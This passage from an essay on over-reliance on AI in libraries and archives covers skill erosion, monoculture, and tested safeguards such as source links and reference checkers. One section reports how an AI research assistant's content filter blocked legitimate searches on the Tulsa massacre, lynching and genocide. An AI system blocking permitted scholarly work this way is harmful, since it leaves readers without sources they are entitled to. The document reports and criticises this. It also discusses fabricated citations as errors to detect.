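A well-documented case comes from a Finnish firm of nearly 1,000 people whose services include keeping other companies' accounts. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it, after more interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm's staff used specialised accounting software, not an LLM, but they used it much as people now use AI, to do a difficult job while they remained responsible for the result.

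The job was to track depreciation, the loss in value of assets such as buildings and machines. Finnish companies may record one amount of depreciation in their accounts and another for tax. Accountants must track the difference, because a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on this, so they learn mostly by doing it.

The firm used the software for seven years, according to the 2023 paper, or more than a decade, according to the 2018 one. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The software then calculated the depreciation, filled in a copy of the tax form and drafted answers to questions tax officials were likely to ask. It was so reliable that contact with the tax office dwindled. It could also show the logic behind its calculations. The firm sent one accountant to outside courses to learn about new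 rules and teach the others.

In 2015, managers decided to move everything to one general accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. Neither they nor the accountants knew how much the old software did, so the accountants couldn't say which features they needed in the new system. Somebody rejected the feature that recorded the differences between accounts and tax, calling it a luxury. The accountant with the outside training left soon afterwards.

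Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences, because the remaining accountants did not know that anyone had to. The firm hired consultants from the old software's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

Some of the staff had forgotten how to do the work, and at least one had never done it without the software.

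### How reliance can feed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the firm's trouble as a loop that starts with a burdensome task. People can make the task easier by getting better at it, which is slow, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. If the software works well, they become complacent, and this weakens three things:

- **Awareness of the task.** The accountants seldom opened the software's explanations and lost track of the steps it carried out.
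- **Upkeep of competence.** One accountant often stopped listening in training sessions on new rules, because the software would apply the rules anyway.
- **Assessment of the output.** Another pasted the software's suggested replies into her answers to tax officials without much thought.

As people's skills fade, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.

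The firm as a whole fell into a similar loop. The work was getting done faster and without visible errors, so managers saw no need to enforce training. They encouraged most accountants to attend courses but did not require it, and they never tested anyone's skills.

The explanations may even have made the problem worse. The researchers think the accountants felt safer relying on the software because they could look up its logic if they needed to. Citations in an AI answer could have the same effect on a reader who never opens them.

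The interviews support some parts of the loop better than others. Several accountants described paying less attention, but nobody had measured their skills before, during or after those years. They wanted the software back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the manual work was, though few professionals like admitting that they have forgotten part of their job. Lack of practice, which worried Bainbridge, could have caused much the same loss even in accountants who read every explanation. The last step, in which fading skill leads to deeper reliance, is the least certain, because the accountants had left nearly everything to the software from early on.

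The case of one firm shows that an organisation can lose a skill without noticing and suggests how this happens, but it can't show how often. The researchers found the case by chance while interviewing staff about automation in general, and only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Published cases could make the problem look more or less common than it is, because nobody has much reason to write about firms that drop a tool and cope, and firms that struggle have a reason to keep quiet. The 2018 paper suggests comparing several firms that used the same software, some of which later dropped it.

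### Recovery, and whether the software was worth it

The accountants relearned the work by reading the law and the old software's manual, asking colleagues in other departments, and using spreadsheets exported from the software to work out how it had made its calculations. They could still open old client records in the software and compare its figures with their own. The firm ran workshops on example cases, sent staff to courses that were now compulsory, and had them write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

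The accountants' manager was frustrated that the firm had dropped the software without an equivalent replacement. He told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that "automation is the way to go" because profit margins in outsourced accounting are so thin. He also saw some benefit in returning to manual work, since people who understand a calculation can notice when software gets it wrong. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again in its new system.

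His view is reasonable. Suppose the software saved ten hours a week for seven years, or about 3,640 hours, and four people then each spent 300 hours relearning the work. The firm would still have gained more than 2,400 hours. These invented figures leave out the consultants' fees and the damage to clients' trust, but a painful withdrawal does not prove that adopting the tool was a mistake. The firm's avoidable error was removing the software before finding out what it did.

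An institution that loses an AI tool might find it harder to recover than the accountants did. The accountants could copy the old software's logic from a spreadsheet, but an LLM's answers don't come from a set of formulas that staff can read. Recovery might be easier in other ways. Cataloguing rules, for instance, are published in detail, whereas the accountants had little written guidance.

### Searches that returned nothing

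A tool can also fail on some topics while working normally on others. In March 2025 the library software company Ex Libris launched an AI research assistant for Summon, a search system that many academic libraries use. Within a week, librarians reported that the assistant returned only an error message for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre", two names for a 1921 attack on Black residents of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Jay Singley, who works in a school library in North Carolina, then tested other terms. Singley's *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* lists 13 more that failed, including "Rwandan genocide", "lynching in the united states" and "covid data".

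The cause was a content filter, software that blocks text it classes as harmful. *When AI Shadowbans Research* (McKissock, 2025) identifies it as the filter in Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service through which the assistant used its LLM. Such filters are meant to stop chatbots from producing content such as hate speech or instructions for violence, but a historian's question about a massacre can contain the same words.

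The filter's effect was worse because the assistant needs the LLM before it can search. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* describes this order in a sister product, which cannot search until the LLM has produced a Boolean query. If a filter blocks the question before it reaches the LLM, no search runs, even if the index holds many relevant sources.

The user sees only "We couldn't generate an answer for your question," which a reader could easily take to mean that the library has nothing on the topic. Singley was nearly certain that a student would change topic and tell nobody. This is a librarian's expectation, not an observation, but it is plausible because the message doesn't mention a filter or suggest an ordinary catalogue search. McKissock points out that such a search could still have found the sources. Concluding from the message alone that none exist is therefore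 a form of over-reliance, though an understandable one.

Even librarians can't always tell why a search has failed. The sister product shows the same message for any question with fewer than two words or fewer than ten characters. If Summon's assistant had the same rule, five of the 15 reported terms, such as "covid" and "Gaza war", would have failed because they were too short. The other ten, including both names for the Tulsa massacre, were long enough, so the filter is still the likely explanation for those.

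The same uncertainty affects later tests. Winona State University's library guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research* reports that on 24 September 2025 the sister product answered "genocide in Palestine" and "War in Gaza" but still returned errors for "COVID-19" and "Gaza War". Both failed searches are only eight characters long, so their length, rather than continued filtering of those topics, may have caused the errors.

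Ex Libris first told librarians that the blocking came from its AI provider's safeguards and was outside its own applications' control. It suggested rephrasing the search, for example as "tulsa black wall street". This advice doesn't help a student who doesn't yet know that the district had that name, or one who has stopped searching because there seems to be nothing to find.

Its parent company, Clarivate, gave a fuller answer in September. *Guardrails for Responsible AI* (2025) says the filter settings suited Clarivate's AI tools when the tools first appeared in May 2024 but proved "over-sensitive" as more people used them. It says that Clarivate has since adjusted the settings, and that searches on genocide and civil rights history now return results while requests for instructions on building weapons are still blocked. Clarivate defends filters as necessary and wants suppliers, libraries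 and researchers to agree on standards for them. McKissock also reported that the change had solved the problem.

No one has published how many searches the filter blocked or how many readers gave up. Tay, whose article on the problem was among his most read, wrote in 2026 that he was still not sure how serious it was.

### Changes behind the same name

Clarivate's new filter settings improved the tool, but they also changed its results without any action by the libraries. A warning to students based on tests in April would have been outdated by October.

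Suppliers can also replace the model behind a tool. Winona State's guide lists GPT-4o mini as the LLM in Primo Research Assistant, while Ex Libris now lists GPT-4.1 mini. There is no sign that the change disrupted anyone's work. But a library that had tested the assistant with the older model would have to repeat its tests to know whether the results still held, even though the newer model may well be better. An archive faces a similar problem if its supplier retires a model halfway through a transcription project. The two halves of the collection may then contain different kinds of mistakes, and staff who check a sample from one half would learn little about the other.

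The documents a tool searches can change too. Primo Research Assistant leaves out material from some providers, including Elsevier and JSTOR, and Ex Libris updates the list as providers decide how AI may use their content. Tay warns that AI search engines such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind depend on abstracts and full texts that publishers have a growing commercial reason to withhold. If a large publisher withdrew its articles, such a tool could find fewer of the relevant papers without any sign of this in its answers.

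A complete outage is much easier to notice. A service that works 99.5% of the time would be down for about ten hours in a 2,000-hour working year. Short outages are a poor guide to the effects of permanent withdrawal, because staff can usually postpone work until the tool returns. At the accounting firm, the most serious error came to light only after months without the software.

### One fault in many institutions

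The filter affected many libraries at once because they all used the same service. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organisations using the same algorithm to make the same kind of decision. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed the idea with a model of hiring. Firms take turns to hire their favourite among the remaining applicants. Each firm can use its own assessment or buy a ranking that is more accurate but identical for every buyer. According to the summary in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms that share the ranking may hire weaker applicants than if each had used its own, less accurate method.

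A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three applicants. Ana is the best, Ben is second best and Carl is third. Suppose a mistaken assessment always ranks Ben first, Carl second and Ana last. If the firms share a ranking that is wrong 10% of the time, they hire Ben and Carl instead of Ana 10% of the time. If they assess applicants independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, they miss Ana only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. When only one firm is wrong, the other hires Ana.

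The result depends on the kind of mistake. If a mistaken assessment instead put Carl first, Ana second and Ben third, one mistake by either firm would get Carl hired. The independent firms would then hire him 36% of the time, compared with 10% for firms sharing the better ranking. Monoculture is therefore most dangerous where the typical error is to overlook something valuable that someone else could have picked up. Archives face this risk when deciding which records to keep. If they all used the same tool and it undervalued the papers of small community groups, every archive might reject them.

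Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever method firms use. They take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm wastes the information that several different ones would provide. Combining several algorithms into one could solve this, but they doubt that is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

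The argument about jobs is less reassuring for libraries. When a firm rejects one applicant, another gets the job, but when a filter blocks a search on the Armenian genocide, no other reader gains a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept that different algorithms would let more people through if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score. A content filter is closer to that case than to a firm filling a set number of jobs.

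Their point about wasted information also applies to searching. If three research teams use the same tool, and it finds the same 70% of the relevant documents each time, together they find 70%. If they use three weaker methods that each find 50% and miss documents independently, together they find 87.5%. Using different methods helps only if someone compares or combines the results, and a reader who sees only one team's work is still better off with the stronger tool.

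Problems can also be easier to find and fix when a system is shared. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that this may be true of discrimination when one algorithm makes every decision. In the case of the blocked searches, librarians at different institutions compared notes on a mailing list, and one supplier fixed the problem for many libraries by changing its settings.

Using several suppliers protects against some faults better than others. According to *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, a librarian's blog post, AI tools from EBSCO, ProQuest and Scite did not block the same topics, so using a second product could have revealed the filter. A second product would protect less against the errors that capable models share even across companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also found this pattern of shared errors in simulated financial markets.

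Lost skills can make a shared system hard to leave. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical model of financial markets, argues that once investors' own judgement has deteriorated, conditions that would have kept them from adopting a common AI system are not enough to make them give it up. The accounting firm could hire consultants, but if hundreds of libraries lost the same tool in the same week, they would all need the same few experts, and the neighbouring libraries they might normally ask for help would have the same problem.

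## Which safeguards have been tested, and with what result

Keeping a second way to do a job protects an institution if a tool becomes unavailable, but it doesn't help people notice the tool's errors. To address that, researchers have tried confidence labels, prompts to stop and think, links to sources, training, and software that looks up references.

A good safeguard makes people accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject right ones, and takes less time than it saves. The harm from rejecting right outputs is easy to overlook in experiments, which often plant errors in half of the answers, while real tools are usually right. Suppose a warning leads people to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones. If half of a tool's answers are wrong, then over 1,000 answers people reject 100 more wrong answers and 25 more right ones. If only a tenth are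 wrong, they reject 20 more wrong answers and 45 more right ones. The harm from rejecting right answers depends on what people do next, since someone who doubts a right answer and looks it up loses only a few minutes.

### Warnings and confidence labels

General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects in the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. A confidence label is more specific because it shows which answers to doubt.

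*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels by showing 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a high or low confidence signal, icons showing sources, or both.

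Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people could barely tell them apart. Answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. The signal had about the same effect on wrong answers as on right ones.

The researchers showed high and low signals regardless of whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate signal helps. People still shifted slightly in the direction of the signal, which means that a signal that is often wrong would do harm.

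People also disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a chatbot that reported high confidence had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

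In a study cited by Warren and colleagues, colouring the doubtful parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more right answers. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 4,927 people, who trusted AI search results less when colours showed the system's confidence, whether that confidence was high or low. They were also less willing to share the results. Trust and willingness to share were measured by ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the colours led anyone to reject a wrong answer.

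### A traffic light for doctors

A signal based on an actual assessment of the advice worked better in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on medical test cases, and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

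Three AI models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings to set the colour. According to Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant all three ratings were 100%.

Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals probably helped, but the true gain could be small.

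That figure averages the cases with flawed advice and the cases with sound advice, so it doesn't show how the signals affected each. If the signals made no difference to the sound cases, the doctors must have gained about 15 points on the flawed ones. But if the signals also made doctors doubt sound advice and lose 5 points there, the gain on the flawed cases must have been about 20. In a clinic where the tool is wrong in one case out of ten, the average score would rise by about 1.5 points under the first pattern and fall by about 2.5 under the second.

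Using planted errors may also have made the signal look better than it is. Because the researchers inserted the errors, other models had a good chance of recognising them, and so did GPT-5.1 itself, which was one of the three raters in the registered plan. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models will often share it, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions, and the signal may then be green. The trial also can't show whether the colours or the accuracy figure produced the effect, because the doctors saw both.

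### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Later work on forcing and AI advice usually builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). Participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing an ingredient to replace and a substitute with a similar flavour. An AI suggested both. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

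When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing groups. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI picked the right one 49% of the time, so forcing undid a little under half of the harm. On the full choice, including the substitute, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

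Forcing did not improve results overall. People in the forcing groups made the best full choice 33% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw the AI's suggestion straight away and 17% for those without AI. The difference between 33% and 35% is not significant. But since forcing did help when the AI was wrong, it may have made people slightly worse at using correct advice.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on work closer to an analyst's. They gave 214 people an AI-written plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, from a library notice to a news summary. Three plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before their final verdict, some participants had to pick a step and work out what the AI was assuming. Others had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group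 answered both prompts, and a control group answered neither.

People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if prompt missed the most. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but the gap between the assumptions prompt and no prompt could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the assumptions prompt worked better than the what-if prompt, but not that either works better than no prompt. Dropouts also left the groups uneven, with 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group. If the less patient people quit the assumptions group, that group would look more careful than it would have if everyone had stayed.

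An adjusted analysis in the same paper contradicts the raw scores. It gives people in the assumptions group less than half the odds of judging the AI's work correctly, compared with people who had no prompt. But it ranks the four groups in the reverse order of the raw scores, and it shows participants doing better on the tasks with planted errors, when the raw scores show them doing worse. This may be because the analysis counted correct judgements as incorrect, in which case it would favour the assumptions prompt.

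Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but those who answered both were not the best at judging the AI's work. A library that chose between prompts by staff preference could easily pick a less effective one.

Making people stop also takes time. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One hid its answer unless the user held down four keys at once, and another made users draft their own reply before it gave one. All six increased workload and took longer than an ordinary chatbot, though they also made people feel that the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero did not measure whether anyone caught more errors. They found that the extra effort was more useful when it went into the task than when it went into managing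 the interface. Drafting a reply first could plausibly help someone judge the AI's version, but holding down four keys is mostly physical effort.

### Explanations and links to sources

The clearest test of source links is a preregistered experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). The 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the AI's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches online.

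| What the AI's answer included | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

With links, people agreed with the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. The rise in agreement with right answers could be chance on its own, but the links clearly affected right and wrong answers differently, as a safeguard should. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

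Explanations can still be worth giving when an AI tool is usually right. In this experiment, people who had links without an explanation got 53% of the questions right, and people who had both got 52%. If the AI were wrong only a tenth of the time and people behaved the same way, those with both would get 74% right and those with links alone 69%. Links alone do better only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time, because explanations help people accept right answers, and an accurate tool gives many more of those. However, the researchers chose questions that most people couldn't answer, and an expert needs less persuasion to accept a right answer.

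An explanation can also expose an error, if people read it closely. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 83% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed with 70% when it was contradictory.

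The links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Links to bad pages may do harm, because people seem to trust an answer more when it has citations, whether or not the citations are sound. Li and Aral found that broken or invented references raised trust in AI search results about as much as valid ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust, though people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

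### How often people open the links

Source links can correct an AI's errors only if people open them, and in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, participants who had opened a source still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1).

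People click on sources even less in everyday searching. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the study covered only the first three sources and retrieved the pages in April, by which time some of the overviews may have changed. Many searches are also too trivial to need checking, and someone who doubted an overview could have run another search instead.

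People still seem to check few references when they are asked to judge a chatbot's answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The sample is tiny, but the task gave the students good reason to check the references.

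People describe their own habits more favorably. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 947 of 1,000 US chatbot users said they verified some of the answers. Both findings can be true, because "some" may mean very few, and the most common way of checking was to look for more information online.

If few people open links, designers can show the evidence inside the answer instead. Warren and colleagues cite research suggesting that people engage more with evidence presented this way, for example under an expandable button, than with links to other sites. The court assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested took the same approach, but nobody compared it with a version without highlighted passages.

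### Training in how AI works

The doctors in both of Qazi's trials had taken courses in using AI, but flawed advice still lowered scores in the first trial. The second trial's registered plan required at least 10 hours of training, and the coloured signals still raised scores, so the training had left room for improvement. Neither trial included untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so training may help a good deal even if it isn't enough.

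By contrast, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from an AI system when they have also had training in AI. That benefit may not come from catching more errors, though. People who learn to ask better questions will get more right answers, but they may still accept wrong ones as readily as before.

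Experience with AI is a poor substitute for training. Li and Aral found that frequent users of AI, and people who had worked in technology, trusted AI search results more than others did. In Ghosh and colleagues' writing experiment, people who knew AI tools better were less likely to revise their first opinion of the AI's work. This may be because experienced users are better at judging a draft at first sight, but neither result suggests that familiarity makes people warier.

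To find out what a course achieves, researchers would have to randomly assign people to take it or not, then test how both groups respond to right and wrong advice. Testing them again some weeks later would also show whether any effect lasts.

### Software that checks references

A reference checker extracts the references from a document, searches for each in databases of published work, and flags those it can't match, so nobody has to become suspicious first. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of these tools on three documents with 104 references. They had already checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33.

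| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Bad references missed | Good references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 |

The bad references include real works with a wrong title, author or identification number, so the table does not show how many invented works each tool missed. One document supplied 26 of the 33 bad references, so the tools could rank differently on another set of papers.

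All five tools wrongly flagged many sound references, partly because they misread the text of PDF files and partly because no database covers everything. HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mostly cover computing and related subjects, and HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one family of language-processing conferences. Both would probably do worse on a history journal or a government report.

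Even a tool with this many false alarms can save time if people use its flags to decide which references to look up. In a paper with 39 sound references and one fabricated one, RefChecker would flag about 20 of the sound references at the rates in this test, and very probably the fabricated one too. A librarian would then look up 21 references instead of 40. HalluCiteChecker would flag only about 11 sound references, but it would miss the fabricated one nearly half the time, which is too often for a court filing. Anyone who treated RefChecker's flags as proof of fabrication would wrongly accuse the paper's author of making up about 20 references.

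A reference that passes may still not support the claim it is attached to, and none of these five tools is built to check that.

### Which evidence is strongest

Source links are the best-supported safeguard. Tests measured people's decisions separately for right and wrong advice and found that the links had a different effect in each case. The main weakness is that few people open the links.

The traffic light ranks second because the trial tested professionals on their own kind of work and found a clear gain. I place it below links because it may have worsened decisions where the advice was sound, which the overall score would not show. Cognitive forcing ranks third. It reduced the damage from wrong advice in one experiment but did not improve results overall, and the experiment on writing did not show that any prompt was better than none.

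Reference checkers are harder to rank. They clearly find bad references, but the test covered only three documents and did not measure what people do with the references that are flagged. The evidence for training is weaker still, because the trials of trained doctors had no untrained comparison group. General warnings rank last, since tests of them found small effects.

Doctors were the only professionals these experiments tested in their own field. Librarians and archivists might respond differently from the public. They routinely open sources, so links could help them more, and a prompt to question assumptions might add little to what they already do.

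None of these experiments followed people for months either. Someone who answers a prompt thoughtfully on the first day may be clicking through it without thinking by the tenth week. People could also stop paying attention to a coloured signal, particularly if the tool is accurate and the signal is green nearly every time. Or they could learn from experience how far to trust each colour.

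## How information professionals can check and limit their reliance

Researchers have mostly tested safeguards one at a time and in a single session, so a complete procedure for everyday work has to combine tested and untested steps. In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured some version of the step, "required" means a court rule or a publisher's policy calls for it, and "reasoned" means it follows from other evidence but has not been tested directly.

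| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Decide how much checking the task needs | Reasoned |
| Write down a first judgement before seeing the AI's | Tested, with mixed results |
| Confirm that each source exists | Required by some courts |
| Open each source and confirm that it supports the claim | Required by some courts; tests of source links support it |
| Search for what the answer left out | Reasoned |
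| Record the query, tool, version and date | Mostly required in some evidence reviews; otherwise reasoned |
| Test a search tool before adopting it | Reasoned |
| Practise without the tool and rehearse losing it | Reasoned |

### How much checking a task needs

How information professionals can check and limit their reliance on AI depends on how much harm an undetected error would do, to readers as well as staff, and how much work it takes to find one.

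| | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| **An error does little harm** | Check a few items, as for a private reading list | Use the output but label it unchecked, as for a rough summary that helps someone decide whether to read a report |
| **An error does serious harm** | Check everything, as for the references in a court filing | Narrow the task or do it without AI, as for a statement that no trial has reported a certain side effect |

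How much an AI tool's output needs checking depends on what the reader will do with it. Ten suggested papers need little checking if a researcher is about to read them all, but much more if a committee will act on a summary of them. Librarians already ask readers what they want an answer for, and can now also use the reply to decide how much to check.

Flemyng and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in a joint position statement for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and three partner organisations. They tell review authors to consider who will use the review, what for, and how much error its conclusions can tolerate.

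### A request about bed alarms

In this invented example, a hospital manager asks the library whether bed alarms, which sound when a patient gets up, reduce falls among older patients. The librarian asks what the answer is for and learns that the hospital may buy alarms for twelve wards. A wrong answer could waste money or put patients at risk, and she can check an AI answer in an afternoon, so she decides to check all of it.

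Before opening the AI tool, she writes down her search terms, the kind of study that would settle the question, and her own guess at the answer. She also copies 12 relevant studies from the reference list of an older review to help her estimate how much the AI missed.

She chooses a "deep research" tool that searches the open web, because hospital reports and guidelines may matter as well as journal articles. Its two-page answer is that alarms reduce falls, and it contains 16 cited claims and 14 references. She saves the answer with her question, the tool's name and version, and the date.

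### Does each source exist?

The librarian searches for the exact title of each reference and opens what she finds. Thirteen of the 14 lead to a real document. The other has an entry in Google Scholar but no text, and the journal's contents page lists a different article on the cited pages. She deletes the reference and the one claim that depends on it. At two minutes a reference, this takes 28 minutes.

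Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, relays a tip from medical librarians to search for a citation's exact title, but warns that this is not foolproof, particularly if the citation came from Google Scholar. Edited databases can also include invented documents. According to UNC Law Library, when the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text and took a few days to remove it. A search result is good evidence only if it leads to the document itself, in the journal, court or archive that supposedly produced it.

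Failing to find a match does not prove that AI invented the source, because a real source can be cited wrongly. Ojala recalls an 1887 paper on dysentery whose Czech title, "O. Uplavici", somebody mistook for the author's name, an error nobody corrected until 1938. Before telling a reader that a work doesn't exist, a librarian can search separately for the author, the journal issue and a distinctive phrase.

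This check takes less time with academic tools that guarantee every cited paper exists. Tay (2026), in *Lost in the AI Search Maze?*, says that Consensus and Undermind generally guarantee this, while tools that search the open web may be more likely to invent sources.

### Does the source support the claim?

The librarian opens the 13 real sources and compares them with the 15 remaining claims. For each claim, she checks whether the study covered the same kind of patient, measured the same outcome, and reached the stated finding with the same degree of certainty. Two claims fail because one study measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms rather than how often patients fell, and another took place in nursing homes. At five minutes a claim, this takes 75 minutes.

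Some tools make citations faster to check. Tay points out that Consensus shows the passage behind each citation and can highlight it in the full paper. The librarian still has to read the surrounding text, because the authors may qualify their result in the next paragraph.

A US appeals court's mistake shows how easily people skip checking what a cited source says. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit published a notice reminding lawyers to verify their filings, but it cited a rule about forms for bankruptcy appeals instead of the rule on lawyers' conduct, apparently because it left out one digit. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) found that a law firm and another judge had repeated the citation. There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake, which the court has since corrected. Checking only that the rule existed would not have caught the mistake,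 but anyone who opened the rule could have seen that it was the wrong one.

Asking the chatbot whether its citations are right is no substitute for opening them, since it may repeat the error.

### What did the answer leave out?

The librarian first checks the AI's answer for her 12 known studies. The AI cited five of them, which suggests a recall of about 42%. This is a rough estimate: even if the 12 studies were a random sample of the relevant literature, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. But she can already see that the answer is far from complete.

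She then runs her own keyword search in a medical database. Tay recommends keeping conventional databases alongside AI tools when missing a paper would matter. Her search finds 15 relevant studies, and the AI cited ten. Six are in both sets, so together they found 19. Two of the studies on her list were in neither search, which brings the total to 21.

The overlap also gives her an estimate of how many relevant studies exist. Her search found six of the AI's ten, or 60%. If the 15 relevant studies she found are also 60% of the total, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25. This assumes that the two searches miss studies independently, but both probably find well-known papers more easily than obscure ones, so the true total is likely higher than 25.

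The 11 studies the AI left out include the three largest trials, none of which found fewer falls. The librarian therefore tells the manager that smaller studies suggest a benefit but the largest trials do not, which is quite different from the AI's answer. She also tells him which sources she searched and when, and says she has probably missed a few studies. The AI was still useful, because it found four studies her own search had missed.

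Neither of her searches covers every type of source well. Tay warns that academic AI tools share a gap in their coverage of books, news and government reports. A second academic tool would probably have the same gap, so she looks for guidelines on the health ministry's website herself.

Finally, she adds the results of her checks to the saved record: 14 references, one not found, two claims unsupported, and five of 12 known studies cited. After a few dozen requests, the library could use records like this to estimate how often the tool is wrong on the questions its readers ask, which a published audit can't show.

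### When a sample is enough

If 1% of a tool's references are false, a document with 40 references has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of containing at least one false reference. Spot checks easily miss a single false reference, so when one would do serious harm, somebody has to check all 40, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes each.

Sampling suits large batches where staff want to know what share of the output is wrong and can tolerate a few errors. But a sample without errors proves less than people may expect. If 5% of a batch is wrong, a random sample of 60 still has about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). Finding none in 60 rules out error rates much above 5% with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be 4% or 5%. When a sample has no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate.

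| Random sample with no errors | Error rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 150 | About 2% |
| 300 | About 1% |

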